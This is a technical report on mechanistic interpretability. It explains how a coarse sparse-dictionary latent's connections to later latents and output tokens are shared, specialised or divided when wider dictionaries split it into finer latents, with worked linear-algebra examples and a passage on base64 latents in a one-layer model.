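# How a coarse feature's downstream connections are divided when it splits into finer features

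## Latents, splitting and the connections between latents

A large language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) by passing the text through a stack of layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe what those layers compute in terms a person can follow. One of their main tools is the sparse dictionary, a large set of learned units called latents. Ideally each latent stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as "this token is a punctuation mark". Researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has. In a bigger dictionary, several narrower latents often replace a broad one, which is known as feature splitting. The broad latent had connections to latents in later layers and to the tokens the model might output. This report is about how the narrower latents' connections relate to those of the broad latent.

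### The residual stream and three kinds of dictionary

For every token the model keeps a vector, the hidden state. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both compute something from the hidden state and then add the result back to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write layer $l$ in two steps, which in slightly simplified notation are

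$$x_{mid}^{l} = x_{pre}^{l} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{attn}^{l,h}(x_{pre}^{l}), \qquad x_{pre}^{l+1} = x_{mid}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_{mid}^{l}).$$

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because it is additive, an inner product can measure a connection between two distant layers.

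The neurons inside an MLP make poor units of description, because many of them respond to a jumble of unrelated inputs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In the notation of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE takes a vector $x$ of the model's activations and computes

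$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{enc}x + b^{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{dec}f(x) + b^{dec}.$$

The first formula is the encoder. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one latent, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative or small values to zero. The second formula is the decoder, which approximately reconstructs $x$. Each latent therefore has an encoder vector (its row of $W^{enc}$), which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector (its column of $W^{dec}$), which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises or caps the number of latents active at once. Anthropic's papers call these units features, but "latent" is safer because it is an open question whether a given unit matches anything the model itself uses.

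A transcoder has the same two formulas and a different target. Its input is the input of an MLP, and its output has to match the output of that MLP:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1,$$

where $z(x)$ is the list of latent activations and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. An SAE latent describes what is present in the activations at one place. A transcoder latent also stands in for a piece of the MLP's computation.

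Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's main paper on the method, use a further variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT latent reads from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

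Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the approximation of layer $\ell$'s MLP output, and JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The CLT is designed to shorten paths. When a model keeps amplifying the same information across layers, single-layer transcoders produce a chain of near-identical latents, whereas a CLT can represent that information with one latent.

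### What splitting is

The width of a dictionary is its number of latents, which varies widely. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron MLP. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public release of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes a series made for studying splitting, in which each SAE is twice as wide as the one before, from about 16,400 latents to about 524,000. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues have between 300,000 and 30 million latents across all layers.

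Suppose a narrow SAE has a latent that fires on punctuation marks. A wider SAE may instead have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The general punctuation latent is the parent, and the three more specific latents are its children and each other's siblings.

This happens because training favours sparsity. A wide SAE could keep the punctuation latent and add a comma latent beside it, but then every comma would need two active latents. A single latent whose decoder vector contains both the punctuation direction and whatever is peculiar to commas would give the same reconstruction with one active latent, so training tends towards that arrangement. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the punctuation direction is then implicit in the decoder vector of each finer latent. They add that the model may well still use the general concept, so its absence from the wider dictionary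 is not evidence that the model lacks it. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that an SAE can do well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network in this way.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a less clean kind of split, called absorption, in which the general latent remains but does not activate on some inputs where a specific latent has taken over its role.

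### Assigning a child to a parent

The narrow and wide dictionaries usually come from separate training runs, so there is no record of which finer latents a coarse latent split into. Researchers have to infer this, and the two common methods measure different things.

One way to match latents to their parents is to compare decoder vectors. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matches each latent in the larger SAE to the latent in the smaller SAE whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. This assigns a parent to every latent, even those that did not split from one. Some of the new latents in that study share little meaning or activity with their nearest neighbour, and look like additions to the dictionary rather than pieces of an old latent. A matching rule therefore needs a similarity cut-off, and the number of children a parent appears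 to have depends on that cut-off.

The other way compares when the latents fire. If $p$ is the activation of one latent on a given input and $c$ the activation of the other, the overlap that Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use is

$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(p\,c)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(p^2)\;\mathrm{mean}(c^2)}},$$

with each mean taken over all inputs. It is 0 if the two never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. They prove that this measure and the decoder cosine put no constraint on each other. Two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or fire in perfect step with decoder vectors at right angles, and in both cases the dictionaries can reconstruct the activations exactly.

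This matters because a perfect split is close to the first case. In their idealised model, the children share the parent's decoder vector, and each of the parent's inputs activates exactly one child, as strongly as it would have activated the parent. Every parent-child cosine is then 1, but a child's overlap with its parent is $\sqrt{m_i/m}$, where $m_i/m$ is the child's share of the parent's total squared activation. If commas account for 50% of that total, full stops for 40% and question marks for 10%, the overlaps are about 0.71, 0.63 and 0.32. The question-mark latent is as genuine a child as the others, and its overlap is low only because it is rare. An analyst using an overlap cut-off of 0.5 would drop it, along with any connections it had.

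Suvorikova and colleagues define a third similarity, which compares how removing each latent changes the model's output. It compares these changes input by input, so two siblings that never fire together score zero even if they promote the same tokens by the same amount. Finding out whether siblings have the same connections therefore requires measuring each connection separately.

### Three ways to measure an edge

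An edge is a connection from a latent to a later latent or to an output token. Researchers measure edges in three ways, which can give very different results.

The virtual weight comes from the dictionary's parameters alone. For a source latent $s$ and a target latent $t$ in a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell \in L_{st}} W_{dec}^{s,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \Big\rangle,$$

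where $L_{st}$ is the set of layers from the source up to, but not including, the target's. In words: add up everything the source writes before the target reads, and take the inner product with the target's encoder vector. In an ordinary transcoder there is one decoder vector and no sum. For an output token, the vector that the model uses to score that token takes the place of the encoder vector. The virtual weight is the same for every prompt, which is its attraction. It is also its weakness, since two latents that hardly ever fire together can have a large virtual weight that never does anything (an interference weight). One correction, called TWERA, weights each virtual weight by how strongly the two latents are active together over a corpus.

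Raw weights can mislead even for latents that fire often. Bricken and colleagues matched latents between two separately trained models and found a pair whose activations correlated at 0.98 while their weights on output tokens correlated negatively. Both latents fire on "pone", an abbreviation of a journal's name in citations, and both strongly promote the full stop that follows it. Their weights disagreed only on the rest of the vocabulary, where they were small and close to noise. Comparing a parent's edges with a child's can mislead in the same way if every target counts equally.

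Attribution measures an edge on one prompt. It is the activation of the source times the total weight of the linear paths to the target:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell})^T\, J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

$J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the residual stream at the source's token position $c_s$ and layer $\ell$ reaches the target's position $c_t$ and layer $\ell_t$. Ameisen and colleagues compute it with the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values on the given prompt, so the change can travel only by linear routes, either straight along the residual stream or through attention heads that copy information from one position to another. The attributions arriving at a target therefore add up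 to its total input before the threshold. An attribution graph shows these attributions as edges for one prompt.

An attention head selects which positions to look at and copies information from them. Because the attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, it shows the copying but not the selection. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the name. The graph has edges from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it omits the more interesting step, which is presumably that a head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but omits how the model determined that B was right. When a latent splits, a child latent could therefore differ from its siblings in how it affects where heads attend, and no edge in the graph would show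 the difference.

The remaining method is to intervene on the real model by changing the source's activation, running the later layers and recording what happens to the target. Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts, one by one, and compared the effects on later latents with the influence that the graph predicted along all paths. The rank correlation was 0.72. This is decent support for the graphs, but weaker support for any single direct edge, because they also held attention patterns fixed in their interventions. Under that condition, as they acknowledge, a direct effect is nearly bound to agree with the graph, so the interventions mainly test indirect effects further downstream.

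A toy example shows how much the virtual weight, the attribution and the effect of an intervention can differ. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, a comma latent has decoder vector (0.6, 0.8), and a later latent that promotes the word "but" has encoder vector (2, 1) and a threshold of 5. The virtual weight is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. On one prompt, the comma latent has activation 3 and an attention head adds a second route with weight 0.5, so the path weight is 2.5 and the attribution is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. Other sources contribute 1.0, which brings the later latent's input to 8.5. This is above the threshold, so the latent fires at 8.5. Switching the comma latent off lowers the input to 1.0 and stops the later latent from firing, so the intervention has an effect of 8.5. On another prompt, the comma latent has activation 1 and the head adds no second route. The virtual weight is still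 2.0, and the attribution is also 2.0. Other sources again contribute 1.0, so the input is only 3.0. The later latent doesn't fire whether the comma latent is on or off, so the intervention has no effect on it.

### Why transcoders give cleaner edges

All this assumed transcoders. Between SAE latents on either side of an MLP, the influence of the earlier one has to pass through the MLP's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues write the attribution as

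$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z},$$

with $z$ the earlier latent's activation, $z'$ the later one's and $y$ the MLP's output. The last factor changes from prompt to prompt. If an experiment on one prompt reveals that a latent for Polish surnames drives some later latent, it remains unknown whether it does so elsewhere, or whether a latent for English surnames would do as well. With transcoders the direct attribution at a single token position is simply the source's activation times the inner product of its decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt. The work of the MLPs in between appears as further latents with edges of their own.

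The difference is bigger than usual for split latents, because siblings fire on different inputs by construction. Suppose a comma latent and a question-mark latent in an SAE had the same decoder vector. Their average edges through an MLP could still differ, because the MLP is in a different state on commas than on question marks. An analyst would then mistake a single decoder direction for two specialised children, a problem that transcoder weights do not have.

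A transcoder imitates the MLPs it replaces, and the imitation is imperfect. When the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues built for their 18-layer research model replaces the MLPs, the most likely next token matches the original model's on half of a set of test prompts chosen to exclude easy cases. Even when the outputs match, the computation that produces them may differ. They also saw signs that the largest dictionaries respond to perturbations slightly less like the original model than smaller ones do. So when a child in a wide CLT has different edges from its parent in a narrow one, some of the difference may come from how well each CLT imitates the model.

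### One edge or several

Suppose the punctuation latent had an edge to a later latent that promotes a space. After the split, that edge might be repeated, with all three children carrying it at about the same strength. An edge to a latent for "an answer follows" might instead be specialised, surviving only on the question-mark child. In a wider dictionary, an edge might also be divided between two latents that both fire on the same comma and each supply half of the parent's original effect. One parent's edges could easily become a mixture of all three types.

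The size of a circuit description depends on whether a parent latent's edges are repeated in every child, each go to a single child, or are divided among the children. Suppose the parent has 20 edges and splits into three children. If every edge repeats, the wider dictionary has 60 edges, which contain no more information than the original 20. If every edge goes to exactly one child, there are still 20, but they are more informative because the parent had combined effects that belong to different inputs. If the edges divide, there are up to 60 weaker edges, many of which appear in the graph of a single prompt. Those graphs are already hard to read, because even after pruning they often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

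Repeated edges cause problems when analysts compare graphs from different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. The latents also seemed to get less general as the CLT got larger. Comparing the twelve graphs would suggest that the model has a range of mechanisms for producing one word. Analysts deal with this by grouping related latents by hand into a supernode, which they treat as a single node. Grouping loses no information about connections if the latents have the same outgoing edges, but if their edges differ, it erases distinctions that the larger dictionary had found.

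## What the algebra predicts when one latent becomes several

Treating siblings as a single node is harmless only if their edges match. For edges measured by weights, simple linear algebra shows what determines whether they match.

### Shared and specific parts of an edge

Write the decoder vector of child $i$ as a part $c$ that it shares with its siblings, plus a remainder $r_i$ of its own:

$$d_i = c + r_i.$$

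The virtual weight to a target with encoder vector $e_t$ then splits into two inner products:

$$V_{it} = \langle d_i, e_t\rangle = \langle c, e_t\rangle + \langle r_i, e_t\rangle.$$

Every edge splits in the same way as the decoder vector does, into a term $\langle c, e_t\rangle$ that is the same for every child and a term $\langle r_i, e_t\rangle$ that varies from child to child. The first gives a repeated edge and the second a specialised one. This is not a published finding. It follows from the definition of a virtual weight, so no experiment could overturn it. The same holds for output tokens and for CLTs.

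Experiments have to measure how large the two terms are in a real model, because decoder vectors alone don't determine this. A remainder produces an edge only if some target responds to it. Siblings with quite different decoder vectors could still have identical edges if no later latent responds to the directions in which they differ. Suvorikova and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for the model's output. If the later layers act as a fixed linear map, two latents with decoder vectors at right angles can change the output in exactly the same direction, because the map can send both vectors to the same place.

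Similar decoder vectors don't guarantee similar edges either. If all decoder and encoder vectors have length 1, two siblings whose decoder vectors have cosine similarity $\rho$ can differ in their edges to one target by up to $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$. At a cosine of 0.95, this maximum is still 0.32, and it is reached when the target's encoder vector is parallel to the difference between the siblings' decoder vectors.

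Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, use a decomposition of this kind to study training rather than edges. For one parent and one child, they write the child's decoder vector as a mixture of the parent's direction and a direction at right angles to it. The parts of a real decoder vector aren't labelled. One way to look for them is to train a second dictionary, with units known as meta-latents, on the decoder vectors. A remainder may also be specific to one child within its family but overlap with latents in other families. A question-mark latent and a latent for the word "why" could both contain a direction for questions, and would then share some edges despite having different parents.

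### An example with three children

Take four directions $p$, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Think of $p$ as punctuation in general, and of the three $u$'s as whatever is peculiar to commas, full stops and question marks. The children's decoder vectors are

$$d_1 = 0.8p + 0.6u_1, \qquad d_2 = 0.8p + 0.6u_2, \qquad d_3 = 0.8p + 0.6u_3.$$

Each has length 1, and any two of them have a cosine of 0.64. For the parent, take their mean and rescale it to length 1. The mean is $0.8p + 0.2(u_1+u_2+u_3)$, which has length 0.872, so

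$$d_P = 0.918p + 0.229(u_1+u_2+u_3).$$

According to *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), the single direction that best reconstructs two unit vectors with cosine $\rho$ is their normalised mean, which has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with each. This mean is a reasonable guess at what a narrower dictionary would learn. The same argument works for three equally common children, where the parent's cosine with each child is 0.872.

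Now consider three targets, each with an encoder vector of length 1.

| The target reads | Parent | Comma child | Full-stop child | Question-mark child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.918 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $u_1$ | 0.229 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 0.424 | −0.424 | 0 |

The target that reads $p$ has a repeated edge, slightly weaker than the parent's because part of each child's length now lies along that child's own direction. The target that reads $u_1$ has a specialised edge. The parent's 0.229 was an average, and after the split the comma child's edge is 0.6 and the other children's are zero.

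In the last row, the parent has no edge to the target, but the comma child pushes it up and the full-stop child pushes it down by the same amount. Someone with only the narrow dictionary would wrongly conclude that punctuation doesn't affect the target, because the two effects cancel in the parent. Splitting can therefore reveal edges that can't be found by inspecting the parent's weights.

Averaging also hides specialised edges when there are many children. With ten children built in the same way instead of three, the parent's edge to the $u_1$ target drops from 0.229 to 0.073, while the comma child's edge stays at 0.6. The effect is strongest for rare children. If commas, full stops and question marks again have 50%, 40% and 10% of the parent's squared activation, the best single direction is weighted towards the commas. Its edges to targets that read $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are about 0.35,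 0.27 and 0.06, so the question-mark child's edge of 0.6 is about ten times the parent's edge to the same target.

### Why counting edges is not enough

The parent in the table has two non-zero edges, and its three children have six in total. Copying both parent edges to every child would also give six, so we can't tell from the count whether the wider dictionary has added nothing or has uncovered a comma edge and a pair of opposed edges.

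The rank of the table does distinguish the two cases. Put the children in rows and the targets in columns, as in

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 & 0.424 \\ 0.8 & 0 & -0.424 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the children only copy the parent, all rows are the same and the rank is 1. Here the rank is 3, since no child's row is a combination of the other two. The rank can't exceed the number of independent decoder vectors among the children. In the idealised split of Suvorikova and colleagues, all children have the parent's decoder vector, so the rank is 1 whatever the targets are. Their model therefore assumes pure copying and can't serve as evidence for it.

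Weights in real dictionaries contain noise, and a noisy table nearly always has full rank, so it is better to measure how much of the table a rank-1 approximation reproduces. In the example it captures 78% of the summed squares, and a rank-2 approximation captures 99%, so modest noise would hide the third dimension even though the exact rank is 3. The choice of targets matters just as much, because adding ten more targets that read $p$ would raise the rank-1 share from 78% to 97% without any change in the children. An analyst who picks only the parent's strongest edges will therefore tend to find copying.

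A rank of 1 is also ambiguous, because it only requires the rows to be proportional. The rank is 1 whether the children copy the parent's edges exactly or each carry them at half strength. To tell a repeated edge from a divided one, we need to know when the children fire.

### Children that fire on different inputs

Suppose first that siblings never fire together, as in the idealised split. Each child's copy of a repeated edge then keeps its full strength but is active less often. For example, the comma child's copy is inactive on full stops.

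This leads to a simple conservation rule. Consider only the direct route along the residual stream, and average the attribution over a corpus. The expected attribution from a latent to a target is its average activation times the virtual weight. If the parent's average activation is $\bar a$ and the children's are $\bar a_i$, then

$$\sum_i \bar a_i V_{t} = V_{t}\sum_i \bar a_i = \bar a\,V_{t},$$

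because the children share out the parent's inputs among themselves. Again this follows from the definitions. The expected attribution of all the copies together equals that of the original edge, so adding copies adds nothing to the total.

The rule still holds when the children have remainders of their own, but the split can change which inputs the attribution falls on. Suppose the three punctuation marks are equally common, and each adds its child's decoder vector to the activations with strength 1. The narrow dictionary approximates all three by firing the parent at 0.872. The target that reads $p$ gets 0.872 × 0.918 = 0.8 from the parent on every input, the same as it gets from the children. The target that reads $u_1$ gets 0.872 × 0.229 = 0.2 from the parent on every input. After the split, it gets 0.6 on commas and 0 on the other marks, which still averages 0.2. The opposed target averages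 0 both before and after the split.

In the narrow dictionary, the comma-specific attribution was in the reconstruction error. The parent supplied 0.4 too little to the $u_1$ target on a comma and 0.2 too much on the other two marks. These errors cancel over the corpus, so the averages agree.

When the marks are not equally common, the cancellation is only approximate, because the best single direction no longer lies exactly along the average of what the children write. With the 50/40/10 proportions used earlier, the parent's expected attribution to a target that reads $u_3$ is 0.051, and the question-mark child's is 0.060. These are close enough for the rule to be a useful check on matching. If a latent's supposed children together supply much less expected attribution than the latent did, the matching rule has probably missed some children.

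However, the targets can behave differently under the two dictionaries even though expected attribution is exactly the same. Suppose the $u_1$ target has a threshold of 0.5 and no other input. In a model rebuilt from the narrow dictionary, the parent supplies 0.2 each time, so the target never fires. In a model rebuilt from the wide dictionary, the target fires on every comma.

### Children that fire together

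The alternative is that several children are active on the same input and reproduce the parent's contribution between them. If the parent added $x$ to the residual stream and two children now add $d_m$ and $d_n$ with $d_m + d_n = x$, their attributions to any target add up to the parent's:

$$\langle d_m, e_t\rangle + \langle d_n, e_t\rangle = \langle x, e_t\rangle.$$

This holds on every input, not just on average. The shares can be unequal and can differ between targets. One child might supply most of an edge to a space token, and the other most of an edge to the word "but". One child's share can even exceed the whole edge if the other's is negative.

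Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, discuss the simplest case, in which both children point in the parent's direction. They study an influence that attribution graphs omit: where attention heads look. For each latent, they multiply the decoder vector by the next layer's attention weights. This yields a query vector $q$, which affects what a token position searches for, and a key vector $k$, which affects how strongly other positions attend to it. The score between latent $i$ as query and latent $j$ as key in head $h$ is

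$$s_{i,j}^{(h)} = \frac{q_i^{(h)} \cdot k_j^{(h)}}{\sqrt{d_{head}}},$$

where $d_{head}$ is the length of these vectors. Liu and Deng then simulate a head that distributes one latent's attention over all latents in the dictionary. They call the latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten highest-scoring keys receive over 95% of that attention. When they removed such specialists from the running model, attention in the relevant head shifted far more than when they removed other latents with decoder vectors of similar length. The median ratio was between 43 and 2,161, depending on the model and layer, so the weights do identify latents that steer attention.

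Averaged over layers, 53.82% of latents for Gemma-2-9B pass this test but only 9.75% of those for Llama-3.1-8B. One of the explanations that Liu and Deng offer is splitting. A single latent might represent a computational role with decoder vector $x$, whereas a larger dictionary might represent it with two latents:

$$d_m = \alpha x, \qquad d_n = (1-\alpha)x, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Multiplying by the query weights gives $q_m = \alpha q_x$, so every score scales by the same factor, $s_{m,j} = \alpha s_{x,j}$. The other child's scores scale by $1-\alpha$. Each edge is therefore divided between the two children, and a measure that tests one latent at a time can miss both parts.

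Such a loss could be large, because attention depends exponentially on the score. Suppose a query latent scores 12 on ten keys and 0 on the other 16,374 in a dictionary of 16,384. The ten keys receive 99% of its attention. If the query latent splits into two that each score 6 on those keys, the keys receive only 20% of each one's attention, and neither latent comes close to passing the test for a query specialist.

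This prediction doesn't carry over directly to the measured gap, because Liu and Deng's derivation leaves out normalisation "for simplicity" while their measurement includes it. They rescale each decoder vector the way the model rescales the residual stream before attention, which cancels $\alpha$. A decoder vector of half the length therefore gives the same score as the original, and the proposed dilution disappears. A smaller dilution can remain if the children also have directions of their own, as in the worked example, where the edge to $p$ fell from 0.918 to 0.8 with every vector at length 1.

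Normalisation can make divided edges look like repeated edges in the virtual weights. If a dictionary holds all decoder vectors at length 1, two children that both point along $x$ have the same decoder vector, so their shares of the effect can differ only through their activations. Attribution or an intervention is then needed to show that each child supplies part of the effect.

The comparison also changes several things at once. Llama and Gemma are different models with separately trained dictionaries, and the Llama dictionaries are twice as wide (32,768 latents against 16,384). Liu and Deng point out that width would lower the percentage even if the number of specialists stayed the same. That can't be the whole explanation, since the percentages imply about 3,200 specialists per Llama layer and 8,800 per Gemma layer. Liu and Deng also suggest that a latent in a wider dictionary competes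 with more keys, and that some Llama latents may serve attention heads beyond the next layer, which their method doesn't examine. Differences between models could be large too, since even within the Gemma 2 family, the smaller Gemma-2-2B has a rate of 39.54%. The gap is at best a hint of splitting. A cleaner test would vary only the width within one model, and Gemma Scope already has suitable dictionaries for this.

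### When the target splits too

So far the targets have stayed the same, but a wider dictionary in a later layer splits its latents as well. If a source has $k$ children and its target has $m$, one edge becomes a block of $k \times m$ possible edges. Write the encoder vector of target child $j$ as a shared part $f$ plus a remainder $g_j$. Then

$$V_{ij} = \langle c, f\rangle + \langle r_i, f\rangle + \langle c, g_j\rangle + \langle r_i, g_j\rangle.$$

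The term $\langle c, f\rangle$ adds the same number to every entry in the block. The terms $\langle r_i, f\rangle$ and $\langle c, g_j\rangle$ make some rows and columns stronger than others. Only $\langle r_i, g_j\rangle$ can pair a particular source child with a particular target child. If this term is negligible, the block has rank at most 2, however many latents it involves.

A block has real pairing if, for example, the three punctuation children are the sources and three target children have the same vectors as their encoders. The edge between the two parents had a weight of 1. In the block that replaces it, the three diagonal edges, which connect matching children such as comma to comma, each have a weight of 1, and the other six each have a weight of 0.64. Judged by weight alone, one edge has become nine fairly strong ones.

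Most of these edges may never have any effect. If the target children have thresholds of 0.8 and receive no other input, each one fires only for its own source child. The six edges of 0.64 then connect latents that are never active together, so they are interference weights, and only the other three edges have any effect on real text. Counting edges by virtual weight can therefore overstate how many are in use. Splitting at both ends increases the number of potential edges much faster than the number in use. In a chain of three latents, splitting each into three turns two edges into 18 and one path into 27, but only one of those paths is active on a given input if siblings are mutually exclusive.

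Splitting at the target end could also explain the low Llama rate. This follows from Liu and Deng's definition, although they don't propose it. Their test sums the attention on exactly ten keys. In the earlier example, the query latent scores 12 on ten keys. If every other latent in the dictionary splits into two exact copies, it scores 12 on 20 keys. The top ten then receive just under 50% of the attention, so the query latent fails, although its own decoder vector is unchanged. Repeated edges on the key side can therefore lower the pass rate as effectively as divided edges on the query side, and we can't tell from the 9.75% pass rate which is responsible.

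### Why sparsity keeps siblings apart

Whether an edge repeats or divides depends on whether the children fire together, and several theoretical papers from 2026 explain why training should usually prevent them from doing so. They start from the reduction in total activation described earlier, when one dedicated comma latent replaces two active ones. In the worked example, the total on a comma falls from 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 to 1.

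Jin and colleagues generalise this by letting the specific latent take over a fraction $\alpha$ of the general latent's job. If the general feature has strength $z_1$ on an input and the specific remainder has strength $z_2$, the total activation is

$$(1-\alpha)z_1 + \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}.$$

Total activation falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, it is 1.4 at $\alpha = 0$, 1.12 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1 at $\alpha = 1$. A training penalty on total activation therefore favours a complete takeover over a partial one, in which both latents stay active and divide the edges. Dictionaries that cap the number of active latents gain only from a complete takeover, since a partial one still uses two. Neither the penalty nor the cap gives any reason to learn two parallel latents that always fire together, like those in Liu and Deng's derivation, because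 total activation would be no lower than with one latent and more latents would be active.

The pressure to split comes from scoring each input separately, so Jin and colleagues propose a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. For two latents with similar decoder vectors, it squares each latent's activations, sums them over the batch, takes the square root, and adds the two results. The penalty is then usually higher when a feature is spread over both latents than when it stays in one. They prove this under a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs they checked in SAEs with 65,536 latents. If changing the penalty reduces splitting, at least some of the splitting reflects the training objective and not the structure of the language model.

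Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, reaches a broader result by asking what any optimal dictionary must look like. For two latents, the condition concerns the angle $\theta$ between their decoder vectors. Let $\bar z_2$ be the activation of latent 2 minus its average. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of values that

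$$\frac{\bar z_2}{|\min \bar z_2|}$$

takes on inputs where latent 1 is off. Apply this to a latent for dogs and a latent for labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so its activation is at its minimum and the ratio is always −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which would mean that the two latents have the same decoder vector. An optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that fires only when a more general one is active, unless the two point in exactly the same direction.

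Mutually exclusive children pass this test. While the comma latent is off, the full-stop latent is sometimes off and sometimes on, so the ratio runs from −1 to some positive number, and any cosine from 0 to 1 is allowed. Dorrell also shows that a set of exclusive categories is stable under every arrangement of decoder vectors, as long as each category is active on fewer than half of the inputs. Optimality restricts when children fire but not how similar their decoder vectors are, so it doesn't determine whether their edges are repeated or specialised.

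It also does not rule out all overlap. Two latents that vary independently, such as one for commas and one for legal documents, can each fire with or without the other and still satisfy the condition. If they write in a common direction, they will divide edges on commas in legal documents. Dorrell checked an SAE on GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 3,700 latents, or 14 million pairs, on the web text the SAE was trained on. Violations did appear on code and on French and German Wikipedia. For example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely on French text that it was on whenever a latent for words like "as" was. Latents that fire separately on one corpus may therefore overlap on another, and any edges they share would change from repeated to divided.

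Definitions of splitting differ on this point. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define it as replacing a broad latent with several latents whose sets of activating inputs barely overlap and together make up the original set. They call a group of latents that fire together a feature family and treat it as a separate phenomenon. By that definition, what Liu and Deng describe isn't splitting. How often related latents fire together in real dictionaries also depends on sparsity. In a test on words' first letters with 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that the probability of a general latent being active when a related specific one was active rose from 0.41 to 0.99 as the average number of active latents grew. Divided edges should therefore be more common in dictionaries where many latents are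 active at once.

Dorrell's theory also predicts that as the width keeps growing, splitting continues until every ray has its own latent. A ray is a set of inputs whose activations lie in the same direction from the dictionary's bias vector. This result describes ideal dictionaries with a penalty on total activation, so a trained SAE may fall short of it. Once every ray has its own latent, each decoder vector points straight at the inputs it represents, and a latent's edge to a target includes both what those inputs share with others and what is specific to them. An edge that appears once in a narrow dictionary, from a single punctuation latent, would reappear from the latent of every ray that contains a punctuation mark.

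## Comparisons of dictionaries of different width

Researchers can measure the shared and specific parts of an edge in a real model by training dictionaries of different widths on the same activations and comparing a parent's edges with its children's. Bricken and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023, and it is one of the most direct because they used a one-layer language model.

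### Base64 in a one-layer model

In a one-layer model, the only thing that comes after the MLP is the step that scores the output tokens. There are no later latents, so a latent's edges to output tokens are its complete list of edges. Bricken and colleagues approximate the whole list at once by multiplying the latent's decoder vector $d_i$ by the weights that lie between the MLP and the output:

$$w_i = d_i\,W_{down}\,\pi L\,W_{unembed}.$$

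$W_{down}$ contains the MLP's output weights, $\pi L$ is a linear approximation to the model's normalisation step, and $W_{unembed}$ converts the residual stream into token scores. Each list is then shifted so that its median is zero, which doesn't change the prediction because it adds the same number to every token's score. The dictionary is trained only on the MLP's activations, not on these output weights, so if siblings promote the same tokens, it isn't because training rewarded them for it.

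Their best-known example of splitting concerns base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents has a single base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three, which together cover the same inputs. One fires mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ASCII text. For example, the third fires strongly on the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has many more base64 latents.

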